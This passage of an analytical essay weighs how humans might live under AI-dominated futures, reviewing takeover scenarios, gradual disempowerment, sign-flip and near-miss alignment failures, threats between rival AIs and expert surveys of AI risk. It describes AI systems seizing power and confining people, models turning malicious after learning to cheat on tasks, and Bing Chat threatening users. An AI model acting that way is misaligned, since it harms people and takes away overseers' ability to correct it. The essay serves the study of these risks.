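*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* goes further than Christiano and argues that survivors would probably live very well. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of people cheaply getting what they want from them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would not have that reason to make their lives worse. If it set aside some resources for them anyway, it could use those resources for their benefit about as well as physics allows. People would permanently lack the resources to compete with the AI or shape the wider universe, but they could be happy and make their own decisions. The essay assumes that AI systems would care about people at least as much as people would presumably care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, if letting the octopuses live were completely safe and took almost no resources.

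A commenter on the essay objected that a billionaire could also give any stranger a few dollars without missing the money, but doesn't. The author answered that humanity is much harder to overlook than one stranger among billions. Another commenter worried that the arrangement is fragile, because an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out, while one that valued them slightly more would share power with them.

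The essay is right that keeping people comfortable would take few resources, and Greenblatt's figures support this. Most of what an AI would lose by sparing people comes from the initial delay while it moves them to safety or avoids wrecking the planet. Afterwards, he thinks, even giving them an entire star would be a very small loss in comparison. An AI that had already built shelters could make them spacious and pleasant with almost no extra resources, and could later let people leave. If it cared how people's lives went, it would have little reason not to. The example with the stars has a different outcome only because that AI gains so little from what people do with what they have.

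An AI might confine people for security as well as for resources. Soares worries that people could build a rival superintelligence, and that risk gives an AI a reason to restrict even people it likes. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that an AI civilisation could easily provide several superintelligent guards for every human. Such guards might forbid only dangerous research, which would be close to generous care. An AI that was less sure of its control might also limit travel, communication and technology. Light custody is therefore most likely when an AI wants people alive but still regards them as a threat, as it might soon after a hard-fought takeover.

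Lasting neglect is harder to explain after a takeover. An AI that cares nothing for people and expands quickly will probably destroy the environment they depend on, so they won't survive for long. Neglect could last only if the AI expanded slowly or somewhere else. Greenblatt says some AI systems might not want rapid growth, perhaps because they dislike change, but warns that their other activities could still kill people.

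### Losing control gradually

Lasting neglect is easier to imagine if humans lose power gradually. In that case, no AI would have to decide whether to spare anyone. People's standard of living would depend on whether they still had an income after their work lost its value, and on what that income could buy.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that under relative disempowerment, people might live on their investments, government redistribution or a universal basic income. If the economy grew a thousandfold while the human share of income fell from nearly all of it to 1%, people's total income would still be about ten times higher. Crime might fall, public services might improve and culture could flourish. They compare human culture in this scenario to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which have more tools and wider audiences for their art than ever before but little influence on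 the countries around them.

Being ten times richer doesn't help much if land and energy become a hundred times more expensive, as they might under absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think the problem might first appear as rising prices for goods that take a lot of resources to make, and that some necessities might later become unavailable. This could happen while the economy as a whole was booming.

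Rising living standards during the transition would be little reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, based on economists' earlier simulations, in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks. Wages rise at first, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, and then collapse before automation is complete. Voters might therefore see little need to secure a guaranteed income while they still had the power to demand one. Companies and workers would also invest less in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make it harder for people to recover their position later.

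Redistribution could prevent poverty, but people who depended on a government that no longer needed them would be comfortable only as long as its rules favoured them. Kulveit and colleagues liken people in the worst version of this future to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. The comparison is a little misleading because farmers have a use for their cattle, whereas these people would have lost their economic value. They would be more likely to suffer from cuts to their support than from exploitation.

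Kulveit and colleagues also describe a danger that culture could become more harmful to people. Ideologies that badly harm their followers have tended to die out, because they have depended on living, functioning people to spread them. If AI systems could spread an ideology without human help, this limit would weaken, and people could come to live by ideas much worse for them than any that survive today. This could make people miserable even in a rich society. However, the argument is more speculative than the economic one, and it is unclear why AI systems would keep promoting such ideas to people who no longer matter to the economy.

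Kulveit and colleagues believe that absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, but they don't estimate how likely that is. Jedlička argues that the outcome may be less uniform, because countries will adopt AI at different speeds and under different political systems, and because people will respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, widespread fear of losing livelihoods could start a political conflict long before most jobs disappear. Some countries might then protect people's income and property early, while others act too late. People in one country could live comfortably on a guaranteed income while those across the border can no longer afford food.

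## What could make their lives worse than no life at all?

If an AI neglected people, hunger or untreated illness could make some of their lives worse than no life, and the AI would need no motive for this to happen. The other ways it could happen need more explanation, because an AI that keeps people alive must have some reason to, and that reason must be compatible with leaving them in a terrible condition.

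In an early attempt to list such possibilities systematically, Sotala and Gloor suggested that a superintelligence might build workers that can suffer, run simulations containing conscious minds, or pursue a seriously flawed version of human values. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, instead sorted the possibilities by whether the suffering is a side effect of some other activity, caused on purpose by an agent, or the result of natural processes. Because both works are about s-risks, some of their worst scenarios would not make any human's life worse.

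### People as instruments

An AI might keep people because it can get something out of them. This leads to terrible lives only if four things are true:

1. People can provide something the AI wants, such as labour or information.
2. They provide it more cheaply than machines would.
3. The AI gets more out of them by treating them badly.
4. Nothing else the AI cares about makes it treat them better.

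The second condition looks hardest to meet. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by West (2017) that people are "not evil, just lazy", and are cruel mainly when cruelty is the easiest way to get what they want. Factory farms exist because they produce meat efficiently, and they could disappear if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Industrialisation similarly reduced the demand for forced labour, because machines did the work better. Machines don't need sleep or twenty years to grow up, and they don't plan escapes. An AI that could run the world without human consent could presumably build machines that outperform people at every job.

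West admits that this argument is not conclusive, and one gap in it is timing. An AI that seized power before robots could run power stations and chip factories would need human workers until it had built replacements, and those workers could have very hard lives. But the AI would need them less with every new robot, and while it depended on skilled people, it would have some reason to keep them healthy and willing to work. A worker who expected the ordeal to end in a few years might also think the life ahead worth having.

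It is less clear whether an AI would benefit from treating people badly. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and suggest it may be the simplest way to do so. They also cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions push people towards specific actions, as fear does towards escape, while positive emotions such as joy encourage play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers for fixed tasks might therefore build them to feel fear but not joy.

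That worry is about minds an AI designs from scratch. Humans already have both kinds of emotion, so an AI would have to find out how to get the most work from people as they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that anxious or unhappy emulations might be more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor object that Hanson's optimism depends on what is profitable also happening to be pleasant. This is fair, but the pessimistic scenario depends on a coincidence too, and there are no emulations yet on which to test either view.

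Machines are a poor substitute for people if the AI wants to learn about people. Following Bostrom, Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might study psychology by running simulations of humans detailed enough to be conscious, then deleting them. It would probably prefer this to experimenting on living people because it could rerun a simulation as often as it liked. If simulated humans count as human, they could vastly outnumber the survivors of a takeover and largely determine F, the fraction of people who strongly prefer not to exist. However, an AI that wanted to know how people normally behave would have to let many simulated people live fairly normally. F would also leave out those who didn't know they were in a simulation.

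### Goals about people

Cheaper machines would make no difference if an AI's goals were about people themselves. AI systems learn from human writing and human approval, so training could produce one that pursues something like human praise, endless conversation with people or a low human death rate for its own sake.

Suppose an AI's only goal were to prevent deaths. It would keep everyone alive for as long as it could, including people with painful and incurable illnesses who no longer wanted treatment. Relieving their pain would not serve its goal unless the pain threatened to kill them. If it could prolong life much further than it could preserve health, much of the population might eventually judge that dying would be better for them than living longer.

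Sotala and Gloor use the "Anna Karenina principle" to argue that uncontrolled technological development could go badly. The principle is that many things have to go right for a good outcome, and a single failure can spoil it. It is named after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The principle applies at least as well to badly specified goals. People need health, company, some freedom and something to do, and an AI that pursued only one of these could easily leave them without the others.

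Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, calls such goals "proxies from training". He thinks they are unlikely to matter much, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans who happen to be alive. The reader who disputed his other estimates thinks that if some human-related goal did survive a takeover, 99% of the time the AI would satisfy it by simulating crude humans who praised it constantly. The reader admits that the 99% figure is made up. Such simulations might feel nothing, and the AI would then have no need for real people.

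Both objections assume that the AI can replace people with something else. An AI whose goal refers to particular living people, such as preventing their deaths, can't do this. A better objection is that keeping people comfortable takes very few resources, so an AI that kept them alive but miserable would have to care a great deal about whether they live and not at all about how they feel. Training that instils one concern would probably instil a little of the other.

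### Near misses

An AI could also share most of its developers' values but get one thing wrong. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik calls this a "near miss" and argues that it could be worse than an AI with very different values. An AI that only tries to make paperclips has little reason to create anything that resembles a person, while one that has learned roughly what humans care about might fill the universe with such beings and give them bad lives.

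Tomasik's simplest example, which he calls a toy example, is "SignFlip". An AI contains a perfect mathematical description of human values, V, and its developers tell it to make V as large as possible. An error then puts a minus sign in front of V, so the AI makes the world as bad as it can by human standards. The error might come from a cosmic ray hitting a memory chip or from a human mistake. Error-correcting memory could prevent the first, and independent teams checking each other's work could catch the second.

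People make mistakes like this. In 2016, John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fraudulent email asking for his password. An aide asked a colleague whether it was genuine. The colleague meant to type "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account. Tomasik points out that a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

A flipped sign in an AI would probably be easier to notice than a typing error, because a system that did the opposite of what people wanted would fail its first tests, unless the error appeared after testing or affected only a part of the system that the tests didn't cover. The example also assumes that the AI has one explicit formula for everything people value. Today's language models have no such formula, although the reward signals used to train them do have a sign that could be flipped. Sotala and Gloor describe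 a precaution suggested by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that if its goals were reversed, they would not specifically target outcomes worse than death.

Tomasik's second example, "MisconfiguredMinds", is more realistic but less extreme. People ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the creatures it makes suffer from depression, anxiety or other mental illnesses. They suffer far less than the victims of SignFlip because the AI isn't trying to hurt them. If the creatures were human, F could be very high, since they would greatly outnumber everyone born before the mistake. For this to last, the AI would have to be unable to recognise misery or unwilling to correct its error. Tomasik expects the AI to eventually understand what people meant,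 but notes that it might not care.

Compassion itself can go wrong in this way. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free. Tomasik quotes reports that this has become a business in which hunters trap birds to supply the buyers, wait for the release, and catch the birds again. If nobody cared about the birds, this trade would not exist.

An AI could also correctly learn human values that are bad. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. Sotala and Gloor worry that an AI might give too much weight to attitudes like these. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning AI with present-day values could lock in society's failings. This risk seems modest for most humans, since people today care a great deal about their own suffering and can complain about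 it. The risk is greater for unpopular groups. Sotala and Gloor note that many people want criminals to suffer severely, and an AI that enforced this wish without mercy could make a small minority prefer not to exist. This would slightly raise P(one | D), the chance that a randomly chosen person in an AI-dominated future has this preference, but would not change P(most | D).

Too much deference to individuals could also give some people unchecked power over others. Sotala and Gloor imagine developers who instruct an AI to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think it practically certain that some owners would be cruel to the people living under them. An AI could prevent most of this cruelty by guaranteeing that anyone can leave, so the scenario requires developers who take great care to protect the owners' freedom but overlook everyone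 else's.

Better alignment could therefore make near misses more likely before it makes them less likely. Tomasik argues that the risk of a near miss is close to zero with no alignment research, because nobody has aimed the AI at human values, and zero with perfect research. The risk peaks somewhere in between, but he doesn't claim to know where. He also isn't sure that near misses are worse overall than other outcomes. An AI that had learned most human values might refuse to create the worst kinds of suffering, while an indifferent AI would have no values that stopped it from creating them in simulations.

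Tomasik also shows why people who study s-risks take even very unlikely near misses seriously. If the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, a chance of SignFlip slightly above one in a million would more than double the expected suffering. That reasoning doesn't apply to P(one | D), which depends on how many people prefer not to exist, not on how intensely they suffer. A one-in-a-million scenario can therefore add at most a millionth to it.

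### Threats

An AI could also harm people to put pressure on someone who cares about them. Suppose two AI systems are fighting over resources, and one cares about humans while the other is indifferent to them. The indifferent AI threatens to make human lives terrible unless the first gives in. If the first refuses, its rival may carry out the threat so that others will believe it next time.

The Center for Reducing Suffering, which published Baumann's typology, notes that threats of this kind could occur in an escalating war. A threat against people works only on an agent that cares about them, so the concern that would normally keep them safe also puts them in danger. Sotala and Gloor warn that even a safety measure, such as giving an AI the backup goal of reducing suffering, could encourage the AI's rivals to create suffering to control it.

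Greenblatt briefly mentions that the AI in charge of people might make a threat itself, or that another system might pay it to carry one out. He writes that this "would likely result in worse than death outcomes". But he includes threats among the possible motives for killing people or doing something equally bad to them, and he judges such motives "pretty unlikely, but not impossible". He finds it unclear why anyone would care enough about a powerless group to want this. His judgement doesn't cover milder kinds of deliberate harm.

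Intelligent agents might carry out such threats even though fighting wastes resources and both sides would do better with almost any peaceful division of what they are fighting over. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains how they might fail to agree. Each of two AIs can bind its successor to demand 60% of a resource, hoping that the other will see this commitment and accept 40%. But verifying a commitment takes time, so both may commit before seeing what the other has done. They are then bound to demands that add up to 120%. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) lists seven factors that can cause groups of AI systems to fail, including commitment problems and unequal information.

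At the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which tries to prevent s-risks, DiGiovanni studies ways to make failed negotiations less harmful. One is to use a "surrogate goal". An AI that cares about people builds a successor that cares slightly more about something trivial, such as nobody painting a certain asteroid green. The successor would give up as much to protect the asteroid as its predecessor would have given up to protect people, so a rival does best to threaten the asteroid. If negotiations fail, the rival paints the asteroid and nobody suffers. Both sides could also simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting.

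These methods are "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use them by default, but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. An agent may worry that others will make greater demands once conflict is less harmful. An early AI may also rule out the methods by accident. For example, developers might sensibly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. CLR has found, anecdotally, that current AI models mostly reason poorly about such bargains, even when given a lot of explanation. Future systems will presumably reason better, so the greatest danger is that less capable systems make binding commitments first.

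Even if threats were common, humans might not be the hostages. If the target cared about suffering in general, its rival could create simulated minds wherever it liked, without having to reach people whom the target was probably guarding. Humans would be the natural hostages only if the target cared about them in particular, which is quite possible, since humans will have built it. But the rival would also have to be strong enough to reach them, too weak to win without threats, and unable to find a better bargain. So threats are an unlikely cause of very bad lives, but they may account for a large share of the very worst outcomes, because an agent that makes a threat wants the result to be as bad as possible for its target.

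### Cruelty without a purpose

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) used to focus mainly on conflict. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed testing AI systems for properties that would make them more likely to create suffering deliberately while fighting one another. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* now also covers spite, sadism and a desire to punish, which could lead an AI to hurt people when it had nothing to gain.

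These traits could arise through "personas", bundles of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from. Training that rewards one trait may strengthen the others. The agenda notes that models sometimes "turn evil" after additional training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, or after learning to cheat on their tasks. Microsoft's Bing Chat also briefly threatened its users. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) are especially concerned about weak overseers, such as those who fail to detect the cheating.

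This is a reason to doubt that AI systems can only be indifferent or kind. Developers can end up with an AI that behaves cruelly without wanting one or making a sign error. But a model that plays a villain in conversation may have no lasting desire to hurt anyone, and developers have an obvious reason to retrain a model that is openly malicious. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did serious damage but showed no sign of wanting to hurt people. CLR says that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely.

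The malice could come from humans instead. The Center for Reducing Suffering points to the harm caused by dictators such as Hitler and Stalin, and regards sadism and psychopathy in powerful people as a major risk factor. Such a dictatorship would become AI-dominated only if the dictator's AI systems outlived him or escaped his control. They might then keep punishing his enemies.

### Animals under human power

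The way humans treat the species they dominate is the closest thing to evidence about life under a more capable ruler. Pets live in something like generous care or light custody, and zoo animals live in light custody. Farmed animals are the clearest case of use. Wild animals suffer neglect when they lose their habitat to cities and fields. Hostile treatment is uncommon, since people rarely harm animals to blackmail each other.

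Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, while pets and zoo animals are far fewer. The figure somewhat exaggerates the number of farmed animals alive at any moment, because most were chickens, which typically live for only a few weeks. Even so, most animals in human care are probably on farms, which makes the comparison look bleak.

It is harder to say whether a farm animal's life is worse than no life at all. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), the agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk score the welfare of farm animals from −10 to 10, where a negative score means that the animal would be better off not living. They give beef cattle a clearly positive score and caged hens a very negative one, while cage-free hens score higher than caged ones. These scores are their personal judgements. Most slaughtered animals are chickens raised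 for meat, so an overall judgement of farming depends mainly on how one scores those chickens.

| Animals | Closest scenario | Numbers | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Generous care or light custody | Far fewer than farmed animals | Probably good for most that have a caring home |
| Zoo animals | Light custody | Fewer still | Varies with the species and the zoo |
| Farmed animals | Use | 68 billion slaughtered in 2012 | From clearly positive (beef cattle) to very negative (caged hens) |
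| Displaced wildlife | Neglect | No good count | Many die, and little is known about the survivors |

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses the fate of animals differently. It estimates a starting probability from reference classes, which are sets of past events similar to the arrival of superhuman AI. One is the emergence of an unusually intelligent species. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals) went extinct soon after humans arrived, and at current rates about 16% of mammal species could disappear within a century. Other intelligent species have done nothing comparable, so the paper also divides these figures by eight, the number of great ape species, or by 450, the number of primate species. This reduces the 50% for megafauna to about 6% or 0.1%.

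Across all his reference classes, which include earlier inventions and other supposed threats to humanity, the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six. The expected share of humanity's current resources that AI would control ranges from 5% to 60%, and on average it is much larger than the probability of extinction. These estimates allow a substantial chance that people live on under powerful AI systems, but they don't measure how well those people would live.

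Dividing by the number of ape species makes sense when estimating whether AI will come to dominate, since gorillas and chimpanzees never did. It makes less sense for a future in which AI already dominates, because humans are then the only comparable case. The undivided figures apply instead, and they are much more worrying, but a single case is weak evidence about what any other ruler would do.

Comparing people under AI to farm animals is misleading in several ways. Farmers have a use for their animals that a mature AI would probably not have for people. Freitas-Groff notes that humans may get to design the systems that later dominate them, whereas chickens had no influence on human evolution. People, unlike hens, can say what they would prefer, so an AI with any wish to treat them well could ask. This also affects the evidence, since a welfare score is only an outsider's judgment.

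Farming is still a serious reason not to rely on slight concern. Many people are fond of animals and would pay something to save a species from extinction, yet buy eggs from caged hens because they are cheaper. They care enough to protect animals that are not in their way, but not enough to give up a small benefit. An AI that cared about people to the same degree would treat them well only if it had almost nothing to gain by treating them badly.

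## What probabilities have researchers and forecasters given?

Researchers have published many estimates of how likely AI is to lead to disaster. Most concern extinction, loss of control, or a future that falls short of its potential, which overlap only partly with a future whose survivors would prefer not to exist. Some of the estimates still help, because they limit the probability the same researchers could consistently give that outcome.

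### "Extremely bad" outcomes

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

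The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as in 2016 and 2022. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Besides extinction, "extremely bad" would presumably include a world full of people who would rather not exist, but the answers can't be split between the two. A respondent who answered 5% might have meant a 5% chance of extinction and no chance of anything worse, or a 4% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of something worse.

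Each respondent also answered one of three questions that mentioned extinction directly. The most widely used version asked for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because the medians were again 5% or 10%, Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined were of this kind. That is plausible, but we can infer little from it about survivors' lives, because respondents may have counted only disempowerment as bad as extinction, or any permanent loss of power, even one in which humans are generously cared for.

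The chance of fates worse than extinction can't be found by subtracting the answer about extinction or disempowerment from the answer about extremely bad outcomes, because the result would be negative. The mean answer about extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compared with 9% for all extremely bad outcomes together. Perhaps many respondents think that severe disempowerment would not be extremely bad. The wording probably matters too, since people who must divide 100% among five outcomes are reminded of the four that are not extremely bad.

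If the 9% is taken at face value, the average respondent can't consistently give more than a 9% chance to a future in which AI dominates and most people prefer not to exist, as long as that future counts as extremely bad. This limit applies to P(D and most), assuming that the machines described in the survey get built. P(most | D) could be much higher. Someone who accepts the 9% and gives AI domination a 30% chance could put P(most | D) anywhere from zero to 30%.

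AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the group invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. The median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* quotes quartiles from what appears to be the same survey, and they indicate that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less.

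These researchers are more worried than those surveyed in 2023, but their worry is about the same mixed category. Portfolio adds that the sample probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples from. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to asking about extinction in this way, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that different framings of expert surveys produce substantially different results. AI Impacts measures this effect by giving random subsets of respondents different wordings, which is a good precaution but doesn't show which wording produces the most accurate estimates. A question about survivors' preferences would probably be even more sensitive to wording, because few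 respondents would have thought about it.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. Extreme concern was least common for the scenario in which near-full automation leaves people struggling to find meaning in their lives. This may be because researchers don't expect comfortable but idle people to despair, or because they think the scenario is unlikely. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers don't distinguish between these explanations.

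### Takeover with survivors

Paul Christiano, who argued with Soares about whether AI would spare people, gave more detailed guesses in 2023. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 percentage points from AI systems that humans build and 7 from systems that those systems build later. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of humans building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 percentage points due to takeover. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly damages its future in the same ten years.

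Christiano thought that almost all of the takeover risk fell within the ten years, so his estimates imply roughly a 22 − 11 = 11% chance of a takeover that leaves most people alive. Most people would then be about as likely as not to survive a takeover, which is close to Greenblatt's later estimate. If every future with mass death also counts as irreversibly damaged, the chance of a damaged future with most people alive is 46 − 20 = 26%. Takeover accounts for 11 of those percentage points. The other 15 could include gradual disempowerment, but also futures in which humans keep power and use it badly, which are not AI-dominated.

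Christiano's 26% covers a wide range of lives, and his list of estimates doesn't divide it among them. One reader noted that Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is far from the most efficient torture possible, and asked how Christiano would split the probability between the two. In the discussion, he wrote that a world where AI systems care little about humans "seems pretty bad for humans in expectation". That could describe anything from mild poverty to a life worse than not existing, and the average would also be bad if many people died.

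Another commenter gave what may be the estimate nearest to the question. This person thought that "many humans end up living pretty reasonable lives" in about half of takeovers, and so put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20% instead of 30%. If 30% is the chance of a takeover, then reasonable lives account for about 15 points and extinction for nearly all of the rest, which leaves hardly any probability for takeovers that people survive in misery. This is encouraging, but the commenter called the views a quick sketch, and a few percentage points of terrible outcomes could easily be missing from estimates this rough. "Many humans" also may not mean most humans.

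Christiano also cautioned that his numbers were rough. He asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. With errors this large, the difference between two of his numbers is even less reliable than the numbers themselves. He has since become more worried about timing. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That is a reason to raise P(D) for early deadlines, but not to expect worse treatment of the people who live under AI.

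### Forecasts that count deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. They considered two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

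| Deadline | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A death toll is easier to check than a judgement that something is "extremely bad", but it's a poor guide to survivors' lives. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would meet the threshold even if humans stayed in charge and life later returned to normal, while a bloodless takeover that made everyone miserable would not. So the 10% can't be used as an upper bound on P(D and most), unlike the 9% from AI Impacts.

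*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses an even broader standard for a catastrophic outcome, with examples such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a greater than 10% chance of causing such an outcome by 2030 if nothing special is done about them. Because a large financial loss alone would qualify, these estimates have almost no bearing on whether anyone would prefer not to exist.

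One question in a 2022 forecasting tournament was about extinction alone. Grace and colleagues report that superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. Extinction is the most clearly defined outcome discussed here, but these probabilities don't cover how survivors would live.

The panel has also considered quality of life, though over a shorter period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI would be good for the United States overall during the next twenty years, but 68.4% of experts expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. That could matter a great deal, since friends and family are often why people want to go on living. These figures are shares of panellists,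 not probabilities. An expert who sees a 70% chance of a good result and a 30% chance of a horrible one might still answer "positive". Most panellists were also probably imagining a country that humans still govern, since the question covered only twenty years.

### What people mean by "doom"

Surveys of people who work on AI risk tend to produce higher estimates, partly because they use broader definitions. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) contacted about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 responses. He asked how likely it was that the future would be worth drastically less than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%. It was 20% for a similar question about a loss caused by too little technical safety research.

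One respondent found the phrase "drastically less than it could have been" confusing because it could describe either a great future that might have been far better still or a future with "very negative utility". This person answered 20% as a compromise between the two readings and said that the probability of only the second kind of future would be lower. Another respondent included futures in which AI reshapes human preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfies them. People in such a future might be very glad to be alive. The 30% therefore combines futures like this with ones in which people might prefer not to exist.

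A February 2026 survey of 59 people at a summit on existential security, a similarly worried group, used a narrower definition. Their median probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The median is two and a half times that of the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, who answered a similar question without that deadline. The attendees have probably thought about the subject much more than the average AI researcher, but many of them chose their careers because they think the risk is high.

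A December 2025 poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing as much good as they can, asked participants to choose the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The scale put "suffering catastrophe" at the worst end, followed by extinction. Milder scenarios included a thousand people kept in a space station forever, an AI surveillance state with rapidly rising welfare, and a gentle takeover in which the only limits are that people can't settle space or build a rival AI.

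Twenty-one people answered, and about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom. In separate questions, the median probability of mass deaths given human-level AI was 15%, based on twelve answers, and the median for disempowerment without mass deaths was also 15%. Nobody estimated the probability of a suffering catastrophe, because it was an option only in the question about definitions.

One participant's estimates show how much a probability of doom depends on the definition of doom. This person gave a 15% chance of mass deaths and a 60% chance of disempowerment without mass deaths, and expected a ruling AI to help people quickly overcome poverty and ageing. They still counted a takeover without mass deaths as doom because it would greatly reduce the value of the long-term future. Most of their high probability of doom therefore consists of futures in which people would probably want to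 go on living.

The sample is far too small to support a probability. Even if the 21 people had been a random sample of the forum's readers, the true share who don't count disempowerment as doom could easily be anywhere from 60% to 90%. But they chose to open a post about the end of the world and fill in a long questionnaire, so they might be unusually frightened or unusually keen to argue that the fear is exaggerated.

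Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5% before the event, about three times the mean among AI researchers. The change in wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but the paper also attributes it to who chose to attend. A larger poll of forum readers would reduce random error but would not remove this bias.

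### The estimates side by side

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Probability | What it mixes together or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | "Extremely bad" long-run effect, given machines that outperform people at every task | Median 5%, mean 9% | Mixes extinction with misery |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Mixes the dead with the powerless, who may be happy or miserable |
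| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | 22% | Includes every way of treating survivors |
| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversibly damaged future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | Adds mass death and bad human decisions |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) | Leaves out bloodless takeovers and survivors' lives |
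| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% (superforecasters) or 3% (AI experts) | Covers only futures without survivors |
| People working on AI risk, 2021 (Bensinger) | Future worth drastically less because AI does not do what its deployers intended | Median 30% | Mixes terrible futures with good ones that could have been better |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Mixes the dead with the powerless |
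| Forum poll, 2025 | Mass deaths, given human-level AI | Median 15% | Leaves out survivors' lives; 12 answers |

None of the surveys in the table included a question about whether surviving humans would prefer not to exist. Combining their estimates cannot answer it, because each estimate either leaves out the survivors' lives or puts happy and miserable survivors in one category.

### A question for a future survey

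A survey could ask about this directly. It would first ask for the probability that, by 2100, AI systems hold effective power over how the world goes while at least some humans are alive. It would explain that AI does not hold effective power if humans can still remove or overrule it. The main question could then be:

> Suppose this happens. Think of everyone who lives under AI control, from its beginning onwards. What share of them would understand their situation and have reached a settled judgement that having no further life would be clearly better for them than the life they have? Please divide 100% among these possibilities: under 1% of people; 1–10%; 10–50%; 50–90%; over 90%.

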